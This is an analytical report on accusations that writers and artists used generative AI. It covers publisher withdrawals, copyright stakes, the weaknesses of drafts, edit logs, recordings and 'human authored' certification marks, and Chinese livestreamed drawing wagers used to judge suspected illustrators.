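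On 29 July the agents withdrew the manuscript, and the deal with Minotaur ended. In an email to publishers, quoted in Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026), they said they were "no longer able to authenticate" how the manuscript had developed. They did not say AI had written it. Falade hired a lawyer and said he would still try to publish the book.

Nobody has established that the novel contains any AI-generated sentences. The dispute may partly be about what the agents had asked. They wrote in their email that Falade had assured them he wrote the book "without utilizing AI as a resource in the writing or editorial process." A novelist who had used a model only for research could honestly say this, mention the research later and appear to have changed his story. Neither side has published the two sets of answers, so this is only a possibility.

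Plagiarism Today considers the agents' withdrawal of the book telling, since they gave up a commission of probably at least $300,000. This is good evidence that their doubts were sincere, but weaker evidence that they were right. Selling publishers a machine-written novel could hurt an agent's future sales, so an agent could reasonably withdraw a book that was probably written by a human.

### Thélyson Orélien's *C'était ça ou mourir*

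Thélyson Orélien, a 38-year-old Haitian-Canadian writer, had far more to lose when accusations against him spread in September 2026. His prize-winning novel about migration, whose title means "It was either that or dying", was a bestseller. Publishers planned to translate it in more than 20 countries, according to *Top-selling novelist denies AI use, admits plagiarism 'mistakes'* (Rivet, 2026). Critics alleged extensive AI use, and Orélien was also accused of plagiarism. *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written with AI* (Entangled Text, 2026) reports that the novel lost its place in the contest for the Prix Goncourt, France's best-known literary award, over both matters. Entangled Text sells AI writing software and runs a news page about publishing.

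Orélien's Quebec publisher, Éditions du Boréal, defended him at first. In September it said it was helping him compile a detailed record of how he had written the manuscript. On 13 October he published a statement calling the accusations slander and heresy and saying that no sentence in the book came from a machine. He admitted plagiarism in a 2012 short story and a 2013 opinion piece (Entangled Text, *Quebec publisher keeps Thélyson Orélien novel on sale amid AI dispute*, 2026). That damaged his credibility, but copying from other writers over a decade ago is not evidence that a model wrote the novel.

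Orélien then gave up trying to document the novel's origins. Glorieux (2026), in *Quebec author abandons effort to document novel's origins amid AI allegations*, quotes Boréal's co-director, Renaud Roussel, as saying that Orélien had both initiated the effort and chosen to end it. Roussel would have preferred "to be able to provide definitive answers". Boréal kept selling the book and expected a new printing the following week. It said that sales had slowed, while Renaud-Bray, a large bookshop chain in Quebec, had seen no significant change.

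On 21 October, four days after that report, Boréal ended its relationship with Orélien, cancelled any reprint and said it would publish no more of his books. According to *Thélyson Orélien admet avoir utilisé l'IA pour ses recherches* (Bossa, 2026), the publisher cited a detailed external analysis and traces of AI tags in the metadata (information stored in a file alongside the text) of some working documents. Orélien told the newspaper Libération that he had learned of the decision minutes before the announcement. The same day, he acknowledged using AI for "research".

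File metadata is better evidence than style because it doesn't depend on a reader's judgment of the prose. But a tag in a working document could come from a generated chapter or from pasted research notes. Boréal said it could not establish exactly how Orélien had used AI and that there might never be a definitive answer, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author over alleged AI use* (2026).

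Much of the press was less careful. Euronews' *Affaire Thélyson Orélien* (2026) reported in its headline that the publisher had announced AI use "to write" the novel. The statement quoted in La Télé's *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l’IA dans son roman, selon son éditeur* (2026) refers to AI in the "writing process", which could include research. If the research for which Orélien admits using AI was for the novel, the book is at least AI-assisted. Nobody has publicly shown that it is AI-generated.

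Boréal's complaint was partly about honesty. It said Orélien had repeatedly assured it that he had never used AI in creating the novel, and even using AI for research would make that assurance false. His statement of 13 October covered only the book's sentences, meaning and structure, so his later admission does not contradict it. In November the German publisher Rowohlt cancelled its edition, planned for spring 2027. Rowohlt said that undisclosed AI use undermines authorship, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026).

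### Accused writers who kept their publishers or prizes, and one who lost an agent

An accusation doesn't always end this way. H.M. Wolfe's *Daggermouth*, a popular dystopian romance, also attracted claims of AI use in 2026, which remained unproven. Her publisher denied them, KERA reports. A publisher's denial has some weight because its editors have dealt with the author and seen the manuscript, but the publisher also has a financial interest in the book.

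The Commonwealth Short Story Prize had less evidence to work with. In May 2026 its judges chose "The Serpent in the Grove", by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, as the regional winner for the Caribbean, which made it a contender for the overall prize. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) describes a huge debate afterward over whether he had written the story. The Commonwealth Foundation relied on its shortlisted writers' declarations, which did not settle the question. According to the WIRED report, a writer who had won a short story prize, apparently Nazir, denied the allegation.

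Kathryn O'Connor Mertens was in a weaker position in November 2026, when reports said that an agent had dropped her novel *Wild Horse Country*. She denied in a statement that she had used AI to write it, and said she had drafts, handwritten notes and research to show this, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*. Falade listed similar evidence, and in both cases the accusation has been neither proved nor disproved in public.

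### Artists

One of the earliest well-known accusations against an artist was false. In December 2022 Ben Moran, a digital artist in Vietnam, posted a detailed fantasy picture called "A Muse in Warzone" to r/Art, a very large Reddit forum that did not allow AI art. A moderator removed it and banned Moran based only on how the picture looked. Moran offered to show the working file, but the moderator replied that it would make no difference because the design looked so much like AI output, and advised Moran to find another style. Moran published the exchange, which turned many artists against the moderators. Nobody produced any other evidence of AI use.

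The moderator claimed that Moran had used AI, and also that a picture resembling AI output did not belong on the forum, whoever had made it. The moderator could have tested the first claim by checking the working file, but the file was irrelevant to the second. Under the second, artists would have to change their style whenever image generators learned to imitate it.

In another case, the accusation was correct. In November 2026 two artists commented on Instagram that the cover of *This Crown Will Not Rule Me*, by the fantasy author Ilona Andrews, looked AI-generated. The publisher, Tor, confirmed that generative AI had been used in the art and withdrew the cover, according to Entangled Text's *Tor pulls Ilona Andrews cover after finding generative AI despite no-AI clauses* (2026). Both the author's contract and the art contract prohibited generative AI. Andrews now plans to request the project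 files for every commissioned painting.

Of these cases, this one most clearly vindicates suspicion, and it is evidence against the idea that a signed promise is enough. Two people who knew how artists paint noticed the deception that the contract had failed to prevent. Andrews was its victim and still had to replace the cover. Illustrators who have never used a generator will now also face demands for their files.

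### Ending a contract without a finding

| Work | What the publisher, agent or organiser did | What became clear about AI use |
|---|---|---|
| *Shy Girl* | Cancelled the US edition, discontinued the UK one | Probably present; who used it is disputed |
| *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body* | Withdrew the manuscript; the deal ended | Research use admitted; use in the text unproven |
| *C'était ça ou mourir* | Ended the relationship after first defending him | Research use admitted; use in the text unproven |
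| *Daggermouth* | Denied the claims | Unproven |
| "The Serpent in the Grove" | Relied on the writer's declaration | Unproven |
| *Wild Horse Country* | Agent reportedly dropped it | Unproven |
| "A Muse in Warzone" | Removed the picture, banned the artist | Accusation false |
| *This Crown Will Not Rule Me* (cover) | Withdrew the cover | Accusation true |

Only two of the eight cases had clear results, and both concern pictures. This may be partly chance, but pictures are easier to check. A digital painter normally works in a file with many layers, which someone who knows the software can inspect, while a novelist's final file may contain only the words. Accusations against writers also tend to combine several claims, so an author who didn't generate any chapters with AI may still have falsely claimed never to have used it.

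These cases can't be used to estimate how often accusations are right. They reached the press because a large sum, a prize or a well-known name was involved, and publishers may settle many others privately. The public doesn't hear about false accusations that editors quickly dismiss, or true ones that end in a quiet cancellation.

Only Tor withdrew something after confirming AI use that a contract specifically prohibited. Falade's agents said they could no longer vouch for the manuscript's history. Hachette cited its commitment to "original creative expression and storytelling" without ruling on the claims. Boréal said AI had played a part but conceded that it did not know what part, and it justified its decision largely by saying it had received false assurances.

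This practice has a reasonable defence. A publisher deciding whether to invest its money and name in a book doesn't need the proof a court would want before punishing someone. House buyers walk away from doubtful title deeds without proving fraud. An author's inconsistent answers also give a publisher grounds for concern unrelated to detectors.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a work was withdrawn because of doubts about its authorship or because of proof that the author used AI. Wall argues that the cancellation of *Shy Girl* looks like confirmation of AI use, even though it may reflect only uncertainty. Publishers Lunch reported in a headline that Hachette had cancelled the book "For Being AI Generated", which Hachette had not said. SmarterArticles notes that Falade's case had no tribunal, standard of proof or appeal. A cautious business decision can therefore damage an author about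 as much as a finding of fraud would, even when nobody has made such a finding.

Publishers do sometimes tolerate doubt, which complicates this complaint. Boréal kept the novel on sale through about a month of accusations, and even after Orélien had stopped trying to prove his case. It changed its position only when it had evidence that contradicted his assurances. But Boréal already had a successful book in the shops, whereas Falade's novel was still a manuscript and so easier to withdraw. Agents were also offering it to foreign publishers, who would have to rely on the agents' word.

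### Why copyright makes publishers cautious

A publisher that buys a novel pays for the exclusive right to sell it, and in the United States that right depends on a human author. The US Copyright Office set out this position on AI in registration guidance in March 2023. In a 2025 report it said that work made with AI qualifies only where a person has contributed sufficient expressive elements, and that writing prompts is not enough. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, where the owner of a picture had named an AI system as its only author, a federal appeals court confirmed that copyright requires a human author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026.

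Plagiarism Today concludes that a publisher could in theory pay millions for a book that anyone may copy. It calls this an extreme example, and for most accused novels it would be, because the human-written parts of a partly AI-generated work stay protected. A person's selection and arrangement of the material can be protected too. In 2023 the Copyright Office took this approach to the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, protecting its text and layout but not the individual pictures, which the author had made with the image generator Midjourney.

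Suppose a model wrote three chapters of a thirty-chapter crime novel. The publisher could still stop a rival from reprinting the whole book, but might be unable to stop someone from reusing those three chapters. If the author won't say which chapters they are, the publisher doesn't know what it owns. It may also have trouble registering the book, since the Copyright Office expects applicants to declare AI-generated material that is more than trivial. A film studio or foreign publisher buying rights would inherit the same uncertainty. So even an excellent manuscript can be a commercial problem if its agent can't explain where it came from, and the size of the Falade deal made that problem worse.

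It is uncertain how much copyright explains these publishers' decisions. They did not publicly give it as their reason; commentators have inferred it. Wall thinks it was potentially a big part of Hachette's decision. But she also notes that British law can protect computer-generated works, treating the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author, though without moral rights such as the right to be named. Hachette discontinued the British edition anyway. The researcher Rachel Noorda told Publishers Weekly that limits on authors' AI use tend to reflect a market position more than a purely ethical principle, and that Hachette became concerned once reviewers and readers began to push back. Jane Friedman, speaking to KERA, also pointed to public backlash and said that creators regard making language as sacred.

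Friedman added that nobody will know exactly where the legal line falls until courts have examined more cases. But using AI for research does not weaken American copyright, so if Falade and Orélien used a model only to look things up and wrote every sentence themselves, their novels are as well protected as any others. The admission hurt them because their publishers and agents had understood them to say that they had not used AI, and now had to decide whether to believe the rest of what they said.

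## Drafts, recordings and certification marks as proof of human authorship

No document can directly prove that an author did not use AI. A novelist's laptop, for example, would hold no trace of a chatbot she had used on her phone. She may not even know whether AI was used on her book. In the comments on Friedman's *My Concerns About the Authors Guild Human Authored Certification*, a writer asked how anyone could be sure, after years of work, whether an early editor had used AI on the manuscript.

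Creators therefore offer evidence for a different claim, that they developed the work gradually. This *process evidence* includes drafts, sketches, layer files, edit histories and recordings. It makes human authorship more likely, because someone who has a model write a book doesn't normally have months of changing drafts. But a cheat who expects to be asked for drafts can fake them, so the value of the evidence depends on how hard it is to fake.

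### Drafts and notes

The easiest evidence to provide is a folder of old drafts. Bartz has seen authors urge one another to save every draft in a separate, dated file. An editor can then see how a scene changed over several months and ask the author why a character disappeared. Jerry Falade offered time-stamped drafts, notes and WhatsApp messages, but his agents still withdrew his novel, which SmarterArticles said "failed to be provable."

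A computer dates files by its own clock, which anyone can reset. A chatbot can also write a clumsy early version of a finished chapter and plausible notes to go with it. The developer of a rival kind of proof wrote under Friedman's article that writers expect to rely on their drafts, but that revisions are just as easy to fake. Messages sent to other people are better evidence because the recipient has a copy and the messaging service dates it.

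Keeping drafts is almost no extra work for a writer who already does so, but many people overwrite the same file until the book is finished. Drafts also don't help with very short pieces. When a stranger called one of Bartz's writing tips on Substack "infomercial slop", she could not see how to prove she had written it.

### Edit histories

Google Docs saves earlier versions automatically, so anyone with access can scroll back and watch the text grow. The novelist Vera Kurian, whom Bartz quotes, described typing 50 to 60 words a minute with many typos, stopping to think, and going back two paragraphs to correct a word, all signs a checker might look for. Chatbot text arrives in large blocks, faster than anyone types. Ellipsus, which makes a writing program, suggests letting readers see a document's edit history.

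A large pasted block is suspicious only if the writer does everything in one program, and many don't. Authors move between documents and record voice notes on their phones, according to the WIRED report summarised by 凤凰网. One of Friedman's commenters writes entire manuscripts in Scrivener and then moves them into Word for the print version, so the Word histories would begin with finished text, much as they would if someone had pasted in chapters from a chatbot.

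Sharing an edit history also means giving up privacy, because an editor who reads it sees every abandoned sentence. Proof of human's *Cryptographically verify human authorship in Google Docs™* describes a free add-on that gives a document a "humanity score" and a certificate. Its developer says the add-on sends no document contents to outside servers, but it requests permission to see, edit, create and delete all the user's Google Docs documents, which a novelist under contract might reasonably refuse.

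### Time-lapse videos

Illustrators can record the canvas while they draw. Some painting programs, including Procreate, do this automatically and export a time-lapse video. The video shows a rough sketch turning into line work and then colour, including mistakes and corrections. A recording is more convincing than a layered file alone, since an artist can build layers around a generated picture.

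The recording shows only the canvas, so an artist could copy a generated image from a second screen, stroke by stroke, and the video would look normal. Software can also generate the video. Paints-Undo, a free model released in 2024, takes a finished picture and produces a clip of how someone might have drawn it. A careful viewer may still notice strokes that make no sense, but then has to judge by eye whether a model made the video, and the video was supposed to make that kind of judgment unnecessary.

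Proving authorship takes an honest digital artist little extra work if the program was already recording. Someone who paints on paper needs a camera over the desk for the whole job, and no artist can record the making of a picture after it is finished.

### Software that records the writing

WIRED described five products that are meant to give writers something similar: Workings, Blindproof, Wintertext, Human Ink and ObraVera. Their makers say the products can record typing, keep revision histories or attach reliable dates to a text. They don't all collect the same information, which affects what each can prove.

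BlindProof, for example, does not need to record individual keystrokes. According to BlindProof's *How it works*, each time the author saves the manuscript, the program calculates a *fingerprint*, or hash, which is a short string of characters that changes completely if the author alters even a comma. The program records the fingerprint, the time and the length of the document. The text stays on the author's computer, but once a day the program sends a summary to a public timestamping service, which fixes the date in a record that BlindProof cannot change later.

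The author sends the publisher the manuscript and a package of files. BlindProof's *The proof bundle* lists a PDF showing the days worked and the word counts, a machine-readable record, a digital signature and a checking program. The publisher runs the program on the manuscript. If the fingerprint matches one in the record, the publisher knows that this exact file existed on the date recorded there. The check works only on the file as delivered, because a copy editor's first correction would break the match.

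This prevents an author from inventing a writing history after an accusation, but it is much less useful against someone who plans ahead. A cheat could have a model write a novel in January, then add a chapter to the file every week until the summer and collect genuine date stamps. BlindProof's makers concede that the package cannot show which human was at the keyboard, and the fingerprints do not show where the human got the words. Yet on its home page they describe it as verifiable evidence that a human wrote the manuscript over time.

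*Proof of Process* (2026), an unfinished draft submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, identifies the same gap in cryptographic evidence generally. A signature proves that someone held a key and a timestamp proves that a document existed at a certain moment, but neither shows how the document was made. ObraVera's developer similarly acknowledged to WIRED that the product can establish who registered a text and when, but not whether a model wrote it. ObraVera's *Audio Provenance* advertises credentials embedded in sound recordings. These could help a singer show that a recording is not someone else's clone of her voice, but they could not show whether she used a model to generate the backing track.

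An honest author has to install such software before starting the book. According to BlindProof's *For publishers*, the editor also has to install a recent version of the programming language Python and type commands into a terminal, and fully checking the date stamp requires more software. Friedman told WIRED that publishers and agents are unlikely to adopt authentication systems that take extra money or time.

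Writermark, early-stage software that developers can build into a text editor, collects much more. It records key presses, deletions, pastes, cursor jumps and mouse movements, and sends a log to a server every 30 seconds. The server returns a human-authorship score between 0 and 1, the share of the text that the software recorded someone typing, and a map of which passages were typed and which were pasted. It does not store the text.

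### Retyping

In the WIRED report, Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, objected that all such recordings can be faked. A person can read AI text from one screen and type it into another, and the software will record human typing. An automatic typing program can do the same job without the person. Spero sells a competing way of checking authorship, but his objection is sound.

Retyping is also quick. At Kurian's 50 to 60 words a minute, copying out an 80,000-word novel takes 22 to 27 hours, or about half a week's work, while the record is supposed to represent months or years.

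Software could look for the pauses, deletions and jumps around the text that occur when someone is composing, rather than the steady typing of someone copying. Writermark measures some of this. A cheat would then have to fake these patterns or find a program that imitates them. But honest people copy texts too. A novelist who drafts by hand and types up the notebook would produce nearly the same rhythm as a person copying from a chatbot, and a writer who dictates would produce hardly any keystrokes.

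Retyping a text doesn't change its words, so an AI detector can still examine them. This makes a recording and a detector score together harder to beat than either alone. A cheat would need to run the text through a humanizer and then type it out convincingly, which is still not much work for a large advance.

Closer monitoring would make cheating harder, but McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, warn that verification can turn into surveillance of the worker. They propose that systems collect only the minimum record needed to support a claim of human provenance, and never monitor a worker's emotions. These limits seem right as a protection for writers, but they would also leave a cheat with less to fake.

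### The "human authored" marks

A certification mark avoids some of these problems because it relies on the author's promise instead of a record. The best-known one belongs to the Authors Guild, the American writers' organisation, which opened it to members in January 2025 and to everyone else in March 2026. By then more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles, according to Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books*. Britain's Society of Authors runs a partner scheme.

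To use the Authors Guild's mark, an author signs a licence promising that people wrote all but a trivial amount of the text. The Guild then issues a registration number and lists the title in a public database. According to the Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*, the outside company checks only the author's identity, although Literary Hub wrote that authors submit their work for third-party verification. The Guild does not examine the manuscript. Anyone who looks up the book can confirm only that a real person made the promise.

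Other marks do include a check of the text:

| Mark | What the author provides | Check of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Human Authored (Authors Guild) | Signed licence; non-members also prove their identity and pay $10 a title | None |
| Human Authored (Society of Authors) | Signed declaration; members only | None described |
| Verify My Writing | The text and a fee | Pangram; the seal requires a score of at least 95 out of 100 |
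| ProudlyHuman | Signed declaration and the manuscript | Detection software, with an appeal for rejected authors |

*ProudlyHuman's procedure is as its founders described it to the newsletter The Paris End.*

Daily AI News' *Really, you made this without AI?* reprints a count of at least 12 competing labels, with different criteria and different ways of checking. A reader who sees an unfamiliar badge on a cover has little idea what criteria or checks are behind it.

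The Authors Guild says it doesn't check because it knows of no truly reliable test. For *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted*, it ran four of its own articles through five detectors. One rated them between 79% and 100% AI and another between 5% and 41%, but the other three, including Pangram, rated all four at 0%. These results are a good reason to choose a detector carefully, but they are weak evidence against the best detectors.

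The stronger reason for caution is that the checks can miss AI text. When Bartz tested Verify My Writing on a sample of her own prose and on ChatGPT's imitation of it, it classified both correctly. Then the critic Ron Charles gave ChatGPT the transcript of an interview with the company's founder, asked for 500 words in Charles's own voice and submitted the result. He received a certificate reading "100% Human Based". It took 90 seconds, including the $10 payment. One failure doesn't show how often this happens, but it shows that a mark that requires a check can be as easy to obtain falsely as one that doesn't.

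The Guild relies on legal consequences to deter false certification. An author who knowingly certifies AI text has broken a contract, infringed a trademark and possibly committed consumer fraud. Mary Rasenberger, the Guild's chief executive, told Friedman that few people will risk liability of hundreds of thousands of dollars for a certificate. She added that much of the economy depends on enforceable promises. Publishers, for instance, accept an author's signed assurance that a book is original without investigating it.

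Friedman called certification without independent checking "not meaningful", though she is a Guild member and has a marketing partnership with it. She worries less about scammers than about established authors who shade the truth or persuade themselves that their own AI use doesn't count. From a few conversations with small presses that had run their authors' work through Pangram, she guessed that 25 to 50 percent of new books, nonfiction in particular, contain some AI-generated or AI-assisted text. An author's promise is only useful if someone can discover that the author broke it, and the Guild says it doesn't test manuscripts because it can't reliably tell whether AI was used. Rasenberger has told Bartz that the Guild is looking into spot checks with a robust appeals process.

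The mark costs an honest author little money but carries some legal risk, because the rules are open to interpretation. The novelist from the start of this report took one idea from a chatbot's outline and kept two sentences that it had smoothed. The Guild allows AI outlining only "at a very high level", and regards using AI to develop plot and characters as outside the spirit of the mark. It also bars authors from using AI to rewrite full sentences. The Society of Authors permits brainstorming, according to *AI and Copyright*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin. A cautious author in the novelist's position might not sign, even though her book is almost entirely her own work.

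The missing mark would then count against her if readers assumed that unmarked books came from a model. They would often be wrong. The Guild certifies books of any age, but Edwards (2026) explains in *Proud to be a Human Author* that he can't use the British mark on his books first published before 2020, even though nobody could suspect that a model wrote them.

### When a mark tells buyers anything

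McGurk and Khachaturov set out the condition for a useful mark, adapting a model that the economist Michael Spence published in 1973. Spence's idea was that a signal is credible if it is worth sending for people who have the quality in question, and not worth faking for people who lack it. The model needs three quantities:

- π is the premium, the extra amount buyers pay for work that they believe a person made.
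- c_H is what it costs an honest maker to document the work and obtain the mark.
- c_A is what it costs a cheat to claim the mark falsely, including the risk to reputation and the legal liability.

An honest maker gains π − c_H from using the mark, and a cheat gains π − c_A. Honest makers will use it and cheats will stay away only if

c_A > π > c_H

Some invented numbers show how this can fail.

| Premium (π) | Honest cost (c_H) | Cheat's cost (c_A) | Honest maker's gain | Cheat's gain | Who uses the mark |
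|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 150 | 70 | −50 | Honest makers only |
| 100 | 30 | 20 | 70 | 80 | Everyone |
| 100 | 120 | 150 | −20 | −50 | Nobody |
| 200 | 30 | 150 | 170 | 50 | Everyone |

Suppose buyers pay a premium of 100 for marked work, and getting the mark costs an honest maker 30 and a cheat 150. The mark works because only honest makers profit from it. If better software cuts the cost of faking to 20, cheats adopt the mark too and buyers can learn nothing from it. The premium probably won't last long. If buyers notice that only one marked work in five is human and cut the premium they will pay to 20, honest makers lose 10 each time they apply, and they stop.

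In the third row, documentation costs 120, perhaps because it requires filming months of work. Genuine authors then go without the mark, and buyers can't tell them from anyone else. The last row shows that a mark can also fail because it has become valuable, since cheats who wouldn't claim it falsely for a premium of 100 would do so for 200. McGurk and Khachaturov expect both dangers to grow together, since a flood of AI work should raise the premium while better imitation lowers the cost of a false claim.

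They also argue that the condition holds partly by definition, because a human-made mark on an AI-made work is a false claim. This doesn't help a buyer who can't tell that the claim is false.

The model helps explain why the Guild's promise could be adequate for some books and not for others. A cheat's expected cost is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so a $200,000 penalty and a 1% chance give an expected cost of $2,000. That would deter someone who hopes to earn a few hundred dollars more from a self-published romance. If the mark is worth $50,000 to its user, the chance of getting caught would have to exceed 25% to deter cheating. Retyping a novel is similar. Paying a typist for 27 hours is a poor investment for a book that sells 50 copies, but the expense is trivial for a deal like Falade's. Rasenberger's point that most authors are honest also fits the model, because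 their reluctance to lie is a further deterrent.

The premium is uncertain. Friedman knows of no study showing that certified books gain market value, and publishers don't seem eager to certify. If the premium is close to zero, even a $10 fee is too much for a purely commercial author, and most applicants will have other reasons. Friedman suspects that they want to advertise their opposition to AI or feel insecure in the market. Her copyeditor, who reads a lot of fiction, told her that she would value a mark if it were rigorous.

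The cost of proof to honest authors also varies from person to person, which the single figure of 30 doesn't show. A novelist who already works in Google Docs has almost nothing extra to do, while someone who writes by hand may have to change how she works. McGurk and Khachaturov add that informal and low-income workers, migrants and people in the Global South may be least able to afford certification. Under the same scheme, some genuine authors would be in the first row of the table and others in the third. This is one reason Rasenberger, speaking to WIRED, called it an unreasonable burden to make writers prove that they are human, and said the Guild opposes compulsory use of such tools.

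When proof is easier to fake, honest people may also have to supply more of it. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models this for job applicants trying to show their ability. They can submit something AI helps to produce, such as a cover letter, or harder evidence, such as a supervised work trial. Once weaker applicants can easily produce a good letter, a stronger applicant may need a far better one to stand out, and the extra effort can outweigh what AI saves. In some versions of the model, requiring more checking leads the AI company to serve weaker applicants instead of stronger ones, and employers learn less.

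Readers who ask about AI want to know how a book was written, which isn't quite the same as asking how able its author is, but it puts similar pressure on honest people. As models get better at faking drafts, a folder of drafts will persuade fewer editors, and writers will have to add an edit history or a recording. The closest equivalent to Vaccari's supervised trial is for accused creators to redo the work while others watch, as some Chinese commission artists already do.

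## Live drawing trials in Chinese art commission communities

When members of China's online art commission communities suspect that an illustrator used AI, they can challenge the illustrator to an AI *duidu* (对赌). The accuser and the artist each stake money, the artist draws a new picture on a livestream, and community members vote on whether the artist used AI in the disputed one. The term comes from finance, where a company signs a *duidu* agreeing to compensate its investors if it misses a target such as a stock market listing, according to 凤凰网's *23万一场的画师生死局，让几万人在线围观* (2026), a feature on these wagers.

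The fullest account is by Shen and colleagues, who interviewed 17 people they found through posts about the trials on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform. Each interview lasted about an hour. Eleven of the people had been accusers, five had been intermediaries who oversaw a trial and held any money at stake, and three were accused artists. Two had been both accuser and intermediary. All 17 were women aged 18 to 32, and most were students.

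The interviewees reported 20 cases, though some may have described the same trial. Accusers won ten, artists won none, eight were cancelled and two were still in progress. The researchers warn that their findings may underrepresent trials that favoured the artist. The interviews are good evidence of how trials work and what people think of them, but they can't show how often the verdicts are right.

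### What the clients are paying for

Clients in this community mostly order anime-style pictures of characters, often ones they invented, for a birthday or a social media avatar. They buy through platforms such as Mihuashi and Huajia, or message artists directly on Weibo, QQ or Xiaohongshu. Prices vary widely. In Sixth Tone's *Keep Drawing Your 0.5-Yuan Masterpieces, Kid*, a mother describes her 11-year-old daughter offering drawings on a children's commission app for 0.50 yuan (about $0.07) each. 凤凰网 reports that some artists exposed by the trials had charged more than 10,000 yuan for a picture.

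These clients know that image generators exist but still commission artists because they value the effort and the conversations that go into a picture. They expect artists to oppose AI publicly, and they worry that an artist will put their character design into a model without permission. One accused artist, who lost her own trial, explained why clients get angry. A client who can't draw happily accepts a picture and posts it online, and then strangers tell her that it is AI. She feels hurt, has lost money and has no way to check.

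The community has no agreed definition of AI use, however. Members disagree about whether it includes using a model for ideas, tracing a generated image, copying a pose from one, or using automated brushes. The final question in a trial is still just whether the artist used AI.

### Suspicion, and why process videos stopped working

Accusers usually start with small faults in a picture. One posted a list on Xiaohongshu that included a braided chain that broke off where it met a string of beads, a mistake she said no one drawing by hand would make. Others told Shen and colleagues about extra fingers, contradictory lighting, or a style that didn't match the artist's earlier work. One of them had seen layer files in which a highly finished element had no painting underneath.

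Platforms also start disputes. Mihuashi labelled one artist's images AI-generated, and another artist learned from a risk warning on her shop page that she was under suspicion. Zilan Qian explains in *Prove You're Human* that Chinese rules have required platforms to detect and flag suspected AI content since September 2025. Such a flag led to one of the best-known trials, described below.

Most people who suspect an artist of using AI say nothing, partly because they fear the artist's fans. When someone does speak up, the artist's reply largely determines what happens next. Artists used to respond by sharing layer files, posting videos of the drawing process or drawing informally on a livestream. The videos lost credibility once software could fake them. 凤凰网 shows a fake video made by a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. A video could also make things worse, as when one accuser dismissed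 an artist's recording because it began with clean line work and had no rough draft.

People then turned to livestreams of new drawings, which are harder to prepare in advance. At first, no money was involved. An intermediary recalled that a group would ask a suspected artist to draw on camera. Participants later added stakes to discourage artists from disappearing and to compensate those who had been telling the truth. Neither side trusted the other with the money, so they began recruiting a third person to hold it.

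### From the challenge to the drawing

Either side can propose the trial, and accused artists do so surprisingly often. One artist answered a warning post by asking the accuser to sign a bet. Accusers tend to propose a trial when the artist is rude or seems to be stalling, and some admitted doing so in the heat of an argument.

The two sides next settle the terms. According to Shen and colleagues, each usually stakes two to three times the artist's commission price. 凤凰网 gives 500 to 2,000 yuan as the normal range and mentions one trial at 230,000. Some trials stake only a public apology. Artists sometimes propose a high stake to deter a challenger, while accusers lower theirs to persuade a reluctant artist to take part. Some pairs sign a written agreement, and others agree only on the voting procedure. One accuser looked into having a notary formalise the deal, but the artist withdrew when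 she passed on the costs.

Besides holding the money, the intermediary watches the stream, takes screenshots, moderates the chat, prepares the ballot, counts the votes and announces the result. People choose her for her reputation, experience and apparent neutrality, although some participants had hardly checked who she was.

The accuser generally sets the subject and reveals it only after the stream has begun, so that the artist has no time to generate a picture to copy. The subject usually resembles the disputed work in character, angle or style. In some trials the artist picks one image from a set the accuser has prepared. Some accusers accept a shared screen, but stricter ones want a second camera on the artist's hands, tablet and desk. Some also limit the screen's brightness, since an overexposed picture could hide a reference image under the drawing.

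Live drawing trials now typically last two hours, a norm participants adopted partly because earlier trials had become excessive, but some streams still run overnight. Audiences range from three or four people to several thousand.

### One recorded vote

The ballot is an online survey, and voters must show they qualify. An artist might need certification from Mihuashi, and a client might need payment records showing enough past commissions. One accuser gave Shen and colleagues the survey from her case, which had nine questions. The first three established eligibility. In the next five, voters compared the disputed picture with the livestreamed one, first as a refined sketch and then as a finished drawing. In the last, they judged whether the artist had used generative AI. Of 202 voters, 157 (77.7%) said the artist had, and the accuser won.

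A majority that large is weaker evidence than it looks, because the voters had read the same accusation and compared the same pictures, so whatever misled one of them could mislead most of them. If the 202 voters had decided independently, each with a 60% chance of being right, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. Some viewers also follow a chat that the accuser or intermediary controls, and participants described dissenting viewers being muted. The order of the questions may also matter, since five questions about how well two pictures match encourage voters to treat a mismatch as proof of AI, when the artist may have been nervous or had a bad evening.

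The qualifications for voting are also imperfect. Participants conceded that some clients who had spent heavily on art could not recognise AI use, and that Mihuashi does not certify artists for their skill at detecting it. *AI对赌直播* (2026), a self-published article on the news portal Sina, describes an AI-spotting quiz that an intermediary known as Ziran gave to artists and clients she knew. She then posted it online, where more than 40,000 ordinary users did much worse, and concluded that the votes of artists and clients should count for more. The article doesn't give the wider group's scores, and spotting AI in finished pictures is a different task from judging whether the same person made two drawings.

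Sometimes the vote doesn't settle the dispute. In one nearly tied trial, the intermediary was about to refund both sides when a prominent artist stepped in with an opinion. Other disputes have ended the same way.

### What a live drawing can establish

The trial works best against someone who can't draw at the level of the work they have been selling. One accuser thought ten minutes of sketching could be enough in an obvious case. 凤凰网 calls anatomy the simplest test, because drawing bodies well takes long practice. It shows a livestreamed figure with twisted joints beside an accomplished commission by the same artist. A difference that large is strong evidence that the artist had help, from a model or from another person.

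The result of a live drawing trial means much less if the artist can draw well, because a skilled illustrator who saved time by generating a commission with AI can still draw a similar picture on camera months later. Several participants made this point. One intermediary recalled a famous case in which the artist's ability and past work both matched the disputed picture, yet many people still believed he had used AI to retouch it.

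Matching the disputed picture too closely can also count against an artist. One accuser said an artist had reproduced even the picture's errors, which she took as a sign that he had copied a generated image. In other trials, voters look for the same unusual mistakes in both pictures as evidence that one person drew them.

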